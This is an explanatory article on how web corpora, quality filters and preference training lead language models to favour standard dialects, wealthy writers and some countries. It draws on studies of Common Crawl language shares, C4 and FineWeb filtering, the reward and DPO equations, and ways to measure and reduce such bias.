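# Social hierarchy and cultural bias in language models: how training data and human feedback produce it, and how to test for it and reduce it

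## How training can give a model social preferences

A large language model is a computer program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, mostly from the web, and then adjust it to behave like an assistant, in part by paying people to compare its answers. The model can rank dialects, classes or countries even if nobody wrote down such a ranking, because some groups wrote far more of the web than others, and the people who compare answers have their own ideas of what sounds intelligent, safe and fluent.

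A single request, written in two varieties of English, can illustrate how training gives a model social preferences. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who buys theatre tickets for a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies". This is African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. The Standard American English version has "keeps dragging me". Both users want the same advice, so if a model helps one of them less, or describes one as less clever, the only possible cause is the small grammatical differences between their requests.

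### Varieties and their standing

In linguistics, a variety is any form of a language associated with a group or setting. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a population of texts, including speech, grouped by who produced them, in what situation, or when. A dialect is associated with the speaker's background, such as nation, region, class or ethnicity. A register is associated with the situation, so one person's job application and message to a friend differ in register. AAE, like any other dialect, has formal and casual registers. A test that compares casual AAE with formal Standard English therefore mixes the effects of dialect and register, so Kou and colleagues added informal and formal Standard English versions of each request as controls.

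The standard variety is the one that schools, publishers and employers treat as correct. Prestige is the social standing that listeners attach to a variety and, through it, to its speakers. Researchers measure it by asking people what they think of different ways of speaking. Kou and colleagues used such studies to place British English at the top of their scale, Australian English in the middle, and AAE, Singlish (colloquial Singapore English), Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English at the stigmatised end.

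Linguists hold that no variety of a language is inherently better than another. "Who keep dragging me" follows a grammatical rule, though it looks like a slip to someone who knows only standard English. In African American English, a present-tense verb can appear without -s after "she" or a singular noun, so it has the same form for every person. Standard English already does this in the past tense ("I kept", "she kept") without any loss of meaning. The prestige of a pronunciation also varies by place. Pronouncing the r in "car" is prestigious in New York, while dropping it is prestigious in England, so the prestige cannot come from the sound itself. Standard English is still useful to learn because employers and examiners expect it, but it is a mistake to treat one variety as correct and the rest as errors, an attitude that sociolinguists call standard-language ideology.

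### Learning to predict text

The first stage of training is pretraining. Software shows the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with the actual next token (a word or piece of a word), and changes the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. It repeats this many times. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of fully open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and pretraining used most of the computing power.

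Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not yet answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Given "my sister, who", the model assigns some probability to "keeps" and some to "keep", according to what follows similar text in the pretraining corpus. A corpus full of edited prose makes "keeps" more probable, but at this stage the difference reflects only how often each form appears.

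But good prediction also depends on recognizing the kind of text. Suppose that "who keep dragging me" appeared in a corpus mostly in song lyrics and mocking quotations, and hardly ever in legal advice or physics lectures. To predict that corpus well, a model would have to connect the verb form with those settings, and perhaps with what other people in those texts say about the speakers who use it, even if no sentence stated the connection.

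Grieve and colleagues argue that any collection of texts is a sample from some variety of language, namely the narrowest one that includes them all. A model fitted to the collection is therefore a model of that variety, whether or not its developers know which it is, and there is no neutral "English" for it to learn. The linguist Sean Trott illustrates this in *What "language" is a language model a model of?* with an imaginary corpus of 60% Wikipedia articles, 20% news going back to 1987 and 20% social media posts. Changing the proportions or swapping in Victorian books would produce a model of something else. In Grieve and colleagues' view, problems arise when the variety that developers mean to model differs from the one their corpus represents.

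Grieve and colleagues trace two harms to that mismatch. When a group's language is scarce in the corpus, the model predicts it less accurately and works less well for its speakers. A model trained only on American English would tend to misinterpret the British "boot" (of a car) or "underground" (the railway). When a corpus contains many hostile statements about a group, the model learns those associations and can repeat them to any user. To address both harms, they propose a corpus that properly represents the language's dialects, so that more groups describe themselves in their own words.

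Some parts of this argument are stronger than others. The claim that every corpus represents some variety of language is true almost by definition. The claim that models serve speakers of a variety worse when the corpus contains little of it is empirical, and the mechanism is plain. The claim that better representation reduces stereotyping is weaker, because adding text *by* a group does not remove the text *about* it. The preprint, *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024), acknowledges that a model of a socially balanced English corpus could still produce racist text, because some English text is racist. It suggests giving chosen varieties extra weight, so somebody must decide whose language deserves it. The article is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own.

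*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) also links the dominance of standard varieties in training data to standard-language ideology, and notes that developers' quality filters for web text make the imbalance worse.

### From examples to preferences

Post-training is everything that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict good answers to example requests, token by token. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the classic pattern, used about 10,000 such examples, according to Lambert. The open Tülu 3 recipe used about a million, most of them written by other models. If nearly all the example answers are in Standard English, the model learns to reply in Standard English to both versions of the ticket request, which need not reflect a low opinion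 of the person asking.

To produce preference data, a rater compares two answers to a request and picks the better one, or marks a degree of preference that developers commonly reduce to a winner and a loser. The winner only has to be better than the other answer, so it may still be wrong. Two answers to the AAE user might be identical except that answer A has "your sister, who keeps dragging you" and answer B has "who keep dragging you". A rater whose instructions don't cover dialect still has to choose between them. Lambert lists length, formatting and flattery among the features outside the instructions that sway raters, and a preference for standard grammar could affect their choices in the same way.

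Developers then train a reward model, which gives any answer a single number, r. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry rule, under which the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give a chance of one half, a large positive gap gives a chance near one, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the chances unchanged. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

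Suppose that raters choose the standard wording 55 times in 100 when all else is equal. A score gap equal to the logarithm of 55/45, about 0.20, reproduces this preference. If an answer is already better by 2 points, it wins 88% of the time, and this bonus raises that to 90%, a change hardly anyone would notice when checking the reward model's accuracy. But if the reward model has learned to reward standard wording itself, every standard-sounding answer gets the bonus, including answers to requests that no rater ever saw.

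The rule also gives the same gap whether the 55 percent comes from every rater leaning slightly towards the standard or from one in ten always choosing it while the rest choose at random. Opposing preferences cancel out, so when groups of raters disagree, the larger group determines the direction of the gap.

### What optimisation does with a small preference

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Without a constraint, this would push the model towards strange text for which the reward model's scores are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the average reward when the model moves away from the starting model, which is usually the fine-tuned one. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities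 have moved from the starting model's, so a larger β keeps the two models closer together.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as their starting point. Divide the objective by −β, and the reward and the penalty combine into one divergence, between the new model and a reweighted copy of the old one, plus a term that training cannot affect. A divergence is smallest when the two sides are equal, so the optimum is the reweighted copy itself:

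new probability of answer y ∝ starting probability of y × exp(r(y) / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and rescaling the right-hand side makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. For A and B, the formula multiplies the starting odds by exp(gap/β).

With a gap of 0.20 and a starting model that assigns A and B equal probability, the optimal model produces the standard wording 55% of the time when β = 1, the same rate at which the raters chose it. The share rises to 88% when β = 0.1 and 98% when β = 0.05, so at low β a slight preference among raters becomes a model that almost always uses the standard wording.

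The starting odds matter as much. If pretraining and fine-tuning already favoured the standard wording nine to one, training with β = 0.1 raises its probability above 98%. If raters instead favoured the AAE wording by the same margin, but that wording started with a probability of one in a thousand, it would still end below 1%. A mild preference can therefore nearly eliminate a rare form far more easily than it can make one common.

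These figures assume that training reaches the optimum, which real training does not, and the values of β are only illustrations. A real reward model may also never separate grammar from tone or length. The calculation shows that a small, consistent preference *can* grow, but we would have to measure a given model to find out whether it did.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to show that an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of its new probability over its starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the request. That term cancels because the Bradley-Terry rule uses only differences in reward between answers to the same request. Training can then work directly on the recorded pairs, widening the gap between winner and loser relative to the starting model. DPO leaves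 no separate reward model for an auditor to test, but anyone who has both versions of the model can compute an implicit reward from the ratio of new to old probabilities.

Developers now combine these methods. Lambert treats RLHF as one component of post-training among several. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a method for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics and code. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon*, developers trained five specialist versions using automatic verifiers to score the outcomes, merged them, and only then fine-tuned the merged model on example answers. Models also rate answers in place of people and write training text. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic. Preferences that one model has learned can therefore enter another model's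 training data.

Human comparisons are still valuable, and Lambert reports that leading laboratories guard theirs as a competitive advantage. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents on six model families from five companies and found little about how the companies select and train raters or how the raters' backgrounds might affect the data.

### Four things called bias

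Researchers use the word "bias" for at least four conditions, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Under-representation in the training data is a different problem from worse service. The corpus holds little AAE, and this may be why the AAE user gets poorer advice on tickets than the other user does. But a capable model can serve a rare variety well, and a model can give poor answers to prompts in a variety that is plentiful in its corpus.

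A model can also judge a group negatively while giving its members good advice. It might give both users excellent advice, then rate the AAE writer as less intelligent when it reads their messages in a job application. It might also disparage AAE speakers to a third person who writes in Standard English. A user who looks only at the quality of the advice would miss these judgements.

The remaining condition is that a model expresses one population's values as the default. When asked whether an adult should put a parent's wishes before a career, a model may give the usual answer in one country as if it were common sense. It can do this without insulting anyone or misreading a word. Grieve and colleagues touch on this when they distinguish the values of a society as a whole from those of one group within it. A corpus with the right mix of dialects would not fix this, because people who share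 a dialect disagree about values.

### Two routes into a model

A model can learn to rank some speakers above others from its training data, depending on which texts exist, which of them pass filtering, and what they say about different people. It can also learn a ranking from raters, whose recruitment and instructions affect which answers they reward. In the formula for the optimum, the data's influence appears in the starting probability and the raters' influence in exp(r/β). This separation is imperfect because the starting model has usually been fine-tuned on answers that people or other models wrote.

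The finished model shows only the product of the two factors. If it always answers in Standard English, the cause could be a corpus written mostly in Standard English and raters with no preference, or a balanced starting model and raters who slightly preferred Standard English. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence from the corpus, the preference data and the versions of the model saved between training stages.

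## Checking which languages and countries the training data contain

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, copies billions of web pages in each crawl and publishes the copies for free. Many pretraining corpora start from its archive, so someone who cannot see a company's corpus can still measure much of the source text.

### Counting pages by language

Common Crawl uses software called Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2) to assign each web page in its archive up to three languages, and publishes the share of pages by main language. English was the main language of 41% of pages in March 2026. The 46% that many articles still quote comes from an older crawl. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of language skills, lists the March shares alongside the number of speakers for 30 languages. This selection from those 30 is not a ranking, because Russian and Hindi are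 not among them.

| Language | Share of pages | Speakers (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | over 1,500 |
| German | 5.98% | 135 |
| Japanese | 5.72% | 125 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 4.99% | 1,100 |
| Spanish | 4.66% | 560 |
| French | 4.61% | 310 |
| Polish | 2.04% | 40 |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 370 |
| Icelandic | 0.038% | 0.37 |
| Tagalog | 0.010% | 80 |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | 0.35 |

Polish has three times as many pages as Arabic but about a ninth as many speakers. Icelandic has nearly four times as many pages as Tagalog, though Tagalog has some 200 times as many speakers. This is partly because Filipinos write much of their web content in English, so a language's small share does not always mean that its speakers wrote little. The English total also does not distinguish between dialects.

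Other counts give English very different shares. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), which counts websites instead of pages, gives English 49.5% in August. *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, gives it only 22% of pages on the million most visited sites. OBDILCI argues that earlier methods favour English because they neglect sites in several languages. According to its *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026), a third of the million sites are multilingual, with seven languages each on average, which makes about three language versions per site across the whole million. Even if every site had an English version, English would account for only about a third of the versions.

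Common Crawl's own figure is still the right one to use for a corpus built from its crawl. But that figure describes what the crawler collected, and Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its data have always been biased towards English.

Anyone can repeat the count using the index of the April 2026 crawl, which has one row for each of about 2.19 billion pages and a column for the detected languages. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, offers a short database query that groups the rows by that column. The query runs in a few minutes and costs a few cents. If a page has several languages, the column lists them all, so counting main languages requires keeping only the first code.

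The unit of counting also affects the result. A count of pages gives a one-line notice the same weight as a long article. A count of tokens depends on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into pieces for the model. Burkert and colleagues found that the same Khmer text can take roughly six times as many tokens with one company's tokenizer as with another's, so Khmer's measured share of the same corpus could be much larger with one tokenizer than with the other.

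### Errors in the language labels

Labels for rare languages may be wrong. At the shares above, a crawl of 2.19 billion pages would contain about 2,200 pages labelled Fijian and 900 million labelled English. If the detector mistook one English page in a million for Fijian, about 900 of those 2,200 pages would be English. The same error rate would make no visible difference to the German count. A speaker of the language should therefore read a sample of the pages before anyone relies on a small share. Testing the detector first also helps, and Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) provides a benchmark for this, with web text in 109 languages.

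Detectors can also miss text. CLD2 can identify only 160 languages, and Burkert and colleagues think it undercounts those written in non-Latin scripts. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) explain in *FineWeb2* that when a detector has no label for a language, pages in that language either disappear from the corpus or get labelled as another language. For their own corpus of 5 billion documents from almost 100 crawls, they chose the detector GlotLID because it has labels for 1,880 languages.

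A detector also gives a confidence score for each label, and developers discard documents below a cut-off. The older corpus mC4 used 0.7 for every language. To test whether one cut-off suits all languages, Penedo and colleagues trained small models in nine languages on data filtered at different levels. Arabic and Russian models did best with cut-offs above 0.8. The best cut-off for Swahili was about 0.3, and even that removed almost 65% of the documents labelled Swahili. Some of these were presumably noise or other languages, but a cut-off of 0.7 would have removed more. Penedo and colleagues ultimately set each language's cut-off at its median confidence score minus one standard deviation, with a minimum of 0.3 and a maximum of 0.9.

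### Languages known mainly from the Bible and Wikipedia

A dataset can label a language correctly and include a fair number of pages in it, yet those pages can have very little variety. *FineWeb2* covers 1,868 language-script pairs, and in about 70% of them more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites.

A model can learn a language's spelling, common words and much of its grammar from a Bible translation. The same verses exist in many languages, so the model can also learn which words correspond, which should help it translate. But it cannot learn how speakers bargain, joke with a cousin or describe a fever to a nurse, because the text contains none of this. A translator chose the wording for a solemn purpose, and the people and places are those of the ancient Near East. Wikipedia adds modern names and facts, but its style is impersonal, and volunteers translated some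 of its articles from larger language editions.

A model trained on such text might write grammatical sentences that sound like scripture to a native speaker. It might also learn the language but almost nothing of what its speakers have written about themselves, although Grieve and colleagues expected learning from such writing to be the main benefit of better representation. Listing the most frequent web domains for each language next to the page count would reveal the problem quickly.

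### How far page share predicts translation quality

Burkert and colleagues at the language-services company RWS tested whether rare languages get worse results. They ran 53 models in 82 configurations between March and July 2026. Each model translated English sentences into one of 29 languages and then back into English, and three other models judged how much of the meaning was preserved. The judges compared only the English versions, so they did not need to know the other language. On 300 items, their average ratings correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional linguists, and agreement was no weaker for rare languages.

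The average score for a language correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of its Common Crawl share. On a scale from 0 to 1, Portuguese scored 0.89 and German 0.88, while Guarani scored 0.31, Quechua 0.30 and Fijian 0.29. Judging by German and Fijian, a language with ten times the pages scores about 0.12 higher. The correlation was 0.86 among the ten Indo-European languages and 0.84 among the other nineteen, so it does not come only from a gap between European languages and the rest.

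Maltese is the exception. Its page share is 0.003%, and a line drawn from Fijian to German would give it a score of about 0.47, but it scored around 0.74. Burkert and colleagues suggest that Maltese benefits from being an official language of the European Union, which brings carefully translated parallel documents and steady investment. They did not test this, but it is plausible that a small amount of the right text improves scores more than page share would predict.

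The correlation also does not show how much adding pages would raise a score, because languages with many pages tend to get more attention in post-training too. The gap is narrowing. Between the oldest and newest models in the set, average scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for the ten lowest-resource languages, and from 0.82 to 0.85 for the nine non-English languages in the highest-resource group.

For the benchmark's second task, linguists wrote sentences with and without grammatical errors, and Burkert and colleagues kept the hardest 100 for each language. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36 and most scored near 0, although the models they retested on ordinary errors scored 0.68 to 0.94. Models missed errors more often than they flagged correct sentences. One likely reason is that native speakers often make these mistakes, so the training text contains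 many of them. A model can therefore fail the test because it has learned how people actually write. The benchmark counts only the official standard as correct, and it leaves out languages without a single settled standard, such as Kurdish.

### Counting cultural content

None of these counts describes what the text is about. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this at Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company. They used the language model Command A to tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets by cultural content, subject and place. They also tagged post-training data by the user's task.

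Each item got one cultural tag. "Knowledge" covers facts and traditions, such as the importance of a festival. "Preference" covers values and political opinions, such as regret over Brexit. "Dynamics" covers how people behave in a particular situation, such as what gift to bring to a wedding in Egypt. "Bias" covers stereotypes, and "general" covers looser references, such as a sum in rupees. Everything else counts as having no cultural content. A request for a translation counts as cultural, but a request doesn't count just because it is written in French.

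| Dataset | What it is for | Items tagged | Cultural share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | Training on example answers | 1.51 million | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 62,000 | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya | Example answers, written by a multilingual community | 134,000 | 68% |
| PRISM | Preference data from a multilingual community | 8,000 | 50% |
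| ShareLM | Conversations between real users and models | 2.91 million | 24% |

The overall shares show a large gap between web text and the standard post-training datasets. Aya and PRISM show that this gap is not inevitable, though both are small. Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline from one training stage to the next, which they call a funnel, but the overall shares do not quite fit that pattern because UltraFeedback's is higher than Dolci's.

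Much of the gap comes from the choice of subjects. Mathematics makes up 42% of the Dolci sample and 89% of OpenThoughts, but hardly any of CulturaX. If every subject in Dolci had the same cultural share as in CulturaX, the different mix of subjects alone would lower the total from 65% to about 35%. The rest of the fall, from 35% to 12%, happens within subjects. In the humanities and arts, for instance, the share drops from 88% to 49%.

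This second part is harder to interpret because Sahu and colleagues tagged whole documents in the pretraining data but only the prompts in the post-training data. A long web page has more chances to mention a festival than a two-line request does. The researchers assume that a cultural prompt will lead to a cultural answer, which is reasonable, but a prompt with no cultural content can lead to one too. Tagging only prompts therefore misses answers in which one country's customs are the unstated default. For example, "Plan a menu for my wedding" would probably count as having no cultural content, even if the answer in the training data was a rehearsal dinner and a tiered white cake.

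Sahu and colleagues sampled 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and 10,000 from each other language, so the 65% describes a sample with a far more even mix of languages than the full corpus. They left out Dolci's categories for code and tool use, so the share for the full dataset is probably below 12%. They also counted translation requests as cultural. These requests make up about 28% of the cultural items in the post-training and conversation data, although many of them may teach a model little about how people live.

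Human annotators checked the tags on 100 Aya prompts in each of seven languages or scripts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the tagger and the majority of annotators on cultural tags was only 0.27 for English, compared with 0.61 for Hindi and 0.11 for traditional Chinese. The annotators also agreed little with one another about English (0.32), so the low agreement is partly due to the categories themselves. A difference between 65% and 0.8% is too large to be explained by unreliable tagging, but one between 12% and 18% may not be. Agreement on whether a prompt involved a place was much better, at 0.94 for English.

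### Which countries the text describes

The simplest way to locate text is by the ending of its web address. Common Crawl groups these endings by continent, and in 2026 European endings had 29.7% of pages, Asian ones 8.9%, South American ones 3.0%, North American ones 1.6% and African ones 0.6%. The North American figure greatly understates how much North Americans write, because most American sites use endings such as .com. Together, .com and .net hold 45% of pages, which this method cannot assign to a continent. The method can therefore show that African sites are scarce, but not how much of the web is American.

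Place tags record which country a text describes, which is a different matter from where its author lives. In CulturaX, Sahu and colleagues found that a few countries dominate the cultural text in most of the languages they examined:

| Language | Countries described most often |
|---|---|
| Portuguese | Brazil 74%, Portugal 11%, United States 1% |
| Amharic | Ethiopia 73%, Turkey 3%, Eritrea 2% |
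| German | Germany 63%, Austria 9%, Switzerland 6% |
| Spanish | Spain 32%, Mexico 13%, Argentina 13% |
| Arabic | Egypt 19%, Saudi Arabia 11%, Morocco 6% |
| English | United States 18%, India 8%, United Kingdom 4% |

Spain has well under half of Mexico's population but more than twice Mexico's share of the Spanish text. In the Portuguese text, Spain and France are both among the top five countries, at 0.7% each, while Angola and Mozambique are not. A model could therefore be fluent in Portuguese but trained on very little text about life in Luanda. India ranked first across all languages in both CulturaX and Dolci, but its rank in CulturaX may partly reflect the sampling, which took 10,000 documents from each of India's many languages, the same number as from German.

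Sahu and colleagues tested whether adding languages would solve this by adding them to each dataset one at a time, from the largest to the smallest. The number of places kept rising, but the cultural share soon levelled off. How the data were gathered mattered more than the number of languages, and translating existing material added no new cultural content. A model's skill in a language is also only weakly linked to how closely its answers match the values of that language's speakers.

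### Training with the tags

Sahu and colleagues then used the tags to train Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. They extended Dolci by translating 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages. This gave 3.1 million examples, 15% of which had a cultural tag.

In one experiment, the researchers further trained a finished version of the model on the cultural examples alone. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points on NormAd, which asks whether behaviour is acceptable in a given country, and fell by 0.8 points on BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge about different countries. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 5 points.

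The other experiment started from the base model and kept all 3.1 million examples. Sahu and colleagues wrote the tags into the text, after each prompt and before each answer, and randomly left many of them out so that the model would learn to supply them itself. The resulting model scored 73.4% on NormAd, compared with 65.4% for a model trained on the same examples without tags. Its accuracy was also 6 points higher on BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. Its mathematics score was the same, and its BLEnD score was 1 point lower.

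The tags may help a model recognise when a question depends on a country's customs, which would explain this pattern. They add no facts, so they cannot make up for text that the corpus lacks. However, the gains come from single runs, and the tags also named the subject, task, language and place, so the cultural tag may not have caused them. The tagger's instructions also included sample questions from NormAd and BBQ, the two cultural benchmarks that improved, but none from BLEnD. Even after improving, the model scored 47.3% on BBQ, far below the 67.0% of the finished Tiny Aya, which Cohere trained on a larger and more carefully chosen mixture.

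## Checking whose English the quality filters keep

Developers throw away most of a web crawl before they train on it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied the filters behind several open corpora to a sample of Common Crawl. A filter that keeps only English left 28% of the text. A longer set of rules, which also drops repetitive and badly formed pages, left 13%, and the full procedure for the DCLM-Baseline corpus left 2%. If the filters keep some varieties of English more often than others, a model can learn from a very different mix of varieties than the crawl contains.

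### How filters judge a page

A blocklist, the crudest filter, deletes every page that contains a listed word, whatever the page is about. The makers of C4, an English corpus from the April 2019 crawl, used a list first made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It includes "sex" and a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% belonged to largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

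Other fixed rules filter text by its form. C4's rules delete any line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark and any page with fewer than five sentences, which removes menus and presumably much verse and chat as well.

C4 kept only pages with at least a 0.99 estimated probability of being in English, while FineWeb, a newer corpus from Hugging Face, required 0.65. As with Swahili, a strict cut-off can discard genuine English text, because pages that mix languages or contain many unfamiliar names get lower scores.

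A quality classifier works by comparison, as Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) explain in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. Developers choose a reference set that they consider good, often Wikipedia, books or news, and train a classifier to tell it apart from a random sample of the crawl. They then score every page in the crawl and keep the highest-scoring ones. With a perfect classifier, the score of a page x would be

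score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_crawl(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of such a page in the reference set and p_crawl(x) is its probability in the crawl. Suppose that pages with wording like "who keep dragging me" were a tenth as common in the reference set as in the crawl. They would score 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, while a page equally common in both would score 0.5. The formula has no term for whether the page is true or useful.

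Newer filters replace the reference set with a model's ratings. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, had the model Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with instructions to focus on what children learn in primary and middle school. They trained a much smaller model to reproduce those ratings, used it to score all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, and kept the pages rated 3 or higher. The resulting corpus, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens.

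### What a gap in pass rates does

Suppose a crawl of a million pages includes 1,000 in one variety of English. A filter keeps 10% of those pages and 20% of all the others. A second filter then keeps the same percentages of the pages that remain.

| | Pages in the variety | Other pages | Variety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.100% |
| After one filter | 100 | 199,800 | 0.050% |
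| After two filters | 10 | 39,960 | 0.025% |

Each filter multiplies a rare variety's share by the ratio of the two pass rates, which is one half here. A filter's strictness alone doesn't change the shares. If a filter kept 2% of every variety, the shares would stay the same, though very few pages in the rare one would remain.

The second halving is not guaranteed. Pages that survive one classifier already resemble its reference set, so a similar classifier may pass them at about the same rate as any other page. A blocklist and an educational classifier test for different things, so their effects are more likely to compound. An auditor should therefore measure each filter's pass rates on the pages kept by the previous filter.

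Dodge and colleagues measured how many pages in different varieties of English passed C4's blocklist. They labelled the pages with a classifier that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and census data for the places where people posted them. It estimates whether a text is AAE, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or something else. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages labelled AAE and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned. That left 58% of the AAE pages and 94% of the White-aligned ones, so this one rule cut the ratio of AAE to White-aligned pages by more than a third. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of pages were labelled White-aligned and 0.07% AAE. All these figures depend on the classifier's labels, which later turned out to be unreliable.

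### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* by Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) is the founding study of quality classifiers as a social filter. OpenAI had described GPT-3's filter but not released it, so the researchers rebuilt it from the description. Their reference set contained 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages popular on Reddit, and their comparison set contained 240 million words of Common Crawl. The rebuilt classifier told the two sets apart with 92% accuracy.

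To get the same kind of text from many places, they then collected 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and linked each school to census and education data. For the 968 schools with enough data, they used regression to estimate how the average score depended on each characteristic with the others held constant.

Schools scored higher if they were larger, in a more urban county, or in an area with more graduates and more expensive homes. The individual effects were modest, but their combined effect can be larger. Doubling the median home value was associated with a rise of 1 percentage point, as was an extra 17 points in the share of adults with degrees. The regression predicts a score about 12 points higher for a school in an entirely urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, than for one in an entirely rural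 county with 20% graduates and $100,000 homes. The urban-rural difference accounts for 7 of those points, home values for 3 and education for 2.

All the characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so they predict a school's score poorly. The subject of an article had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling the length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5. The comparison of schools did not control for subject or length, so part of the link with wealth may come from what students at richer schools write about and how long their articles are.

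Gururangan and colleagues also checked the scores against other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same. Among 12,100 essays from an English test for non-native speakers, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. They depended far more on which question the writer had answered. Essays about exaggeration in advertisements scored much higher than essays about travelling in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

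The rebuilt filter therefore measures how closely a page resembles a certain kind of impersonal prose, as its training would suggest. GPT-3's developers used the scores to weight a random draw of pages, so a low score made a page less likely to be included but did not exclude it.

### Websites by occupation and region

School newspapers are unusual websites. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used a much broader sample of 10.3 million English-language websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. The researchers extracted each owner's interests, occupation and country from that page, then ran ten filters on another page from the same site. In one simulation, each classifier removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages.

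When the rebuilt GPT-3 filter removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, it dropped 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents'. Each occupation would have lost about 10% if scores were unrelated to occupation. When the filter kept only the top-scoring 10%, it kept 38% of news correspondents' pages and 37% of game developers'. All five quality classifiers and language-model scorers in the study tended to give lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations, but the association was small.

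The language detectors tended to give low scores to pages from Asia. CLD2, the detector that Common Crawl uses, was 2.4 times as likely to drop a page from East Asia as one from northern Europe. This is partly because 29% of the East Asian sites were about product quality and equipment, a topic that detectors scored poorly in every region. But every detector still gave Asia the lowest scores after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and length. Some English passages scored badly because they contained many product or place names. Other pages had a Chinese version next to the English one. The real gap may be wider, because the sample included only pages that a detector had already judged more likely than not to be English.

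Status does not explain all the results. Individuals did slightly better than organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for editing. A country's scores had no significant link to its economic output. For quality classifiers, topic generally mattered more than region. An estate agent's page in standard English may still score poorly because Wikipedia and the news contain little that resembles a property listing. Selecting mainly by topic still affects whose writing the filters keep, because people in different jobs write about different topics.

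### African American English in twelve corpora

School newspapers and "about" pages don't show how filters treat a dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied AAE directly by running the tweet-trained classifier on 12 open corpora, using samples of the largest ones. The shares below are for eight of the corpora or versions they examined.

| Corpus | Main filtering | Documents labelled AAE |
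|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Very little | 0.18% |
| C4 without its blocklist | Fixed rules, language identification | 0.11% |
| C4 | The same, plus the blocklist | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | Fixed rules, language identification | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Fixed rules, quality classifier | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | Classifier for Wikipedia-like text | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational score | 0.0009% |
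| Dolma | Fixed rules, toxicity filter | 0.12% |

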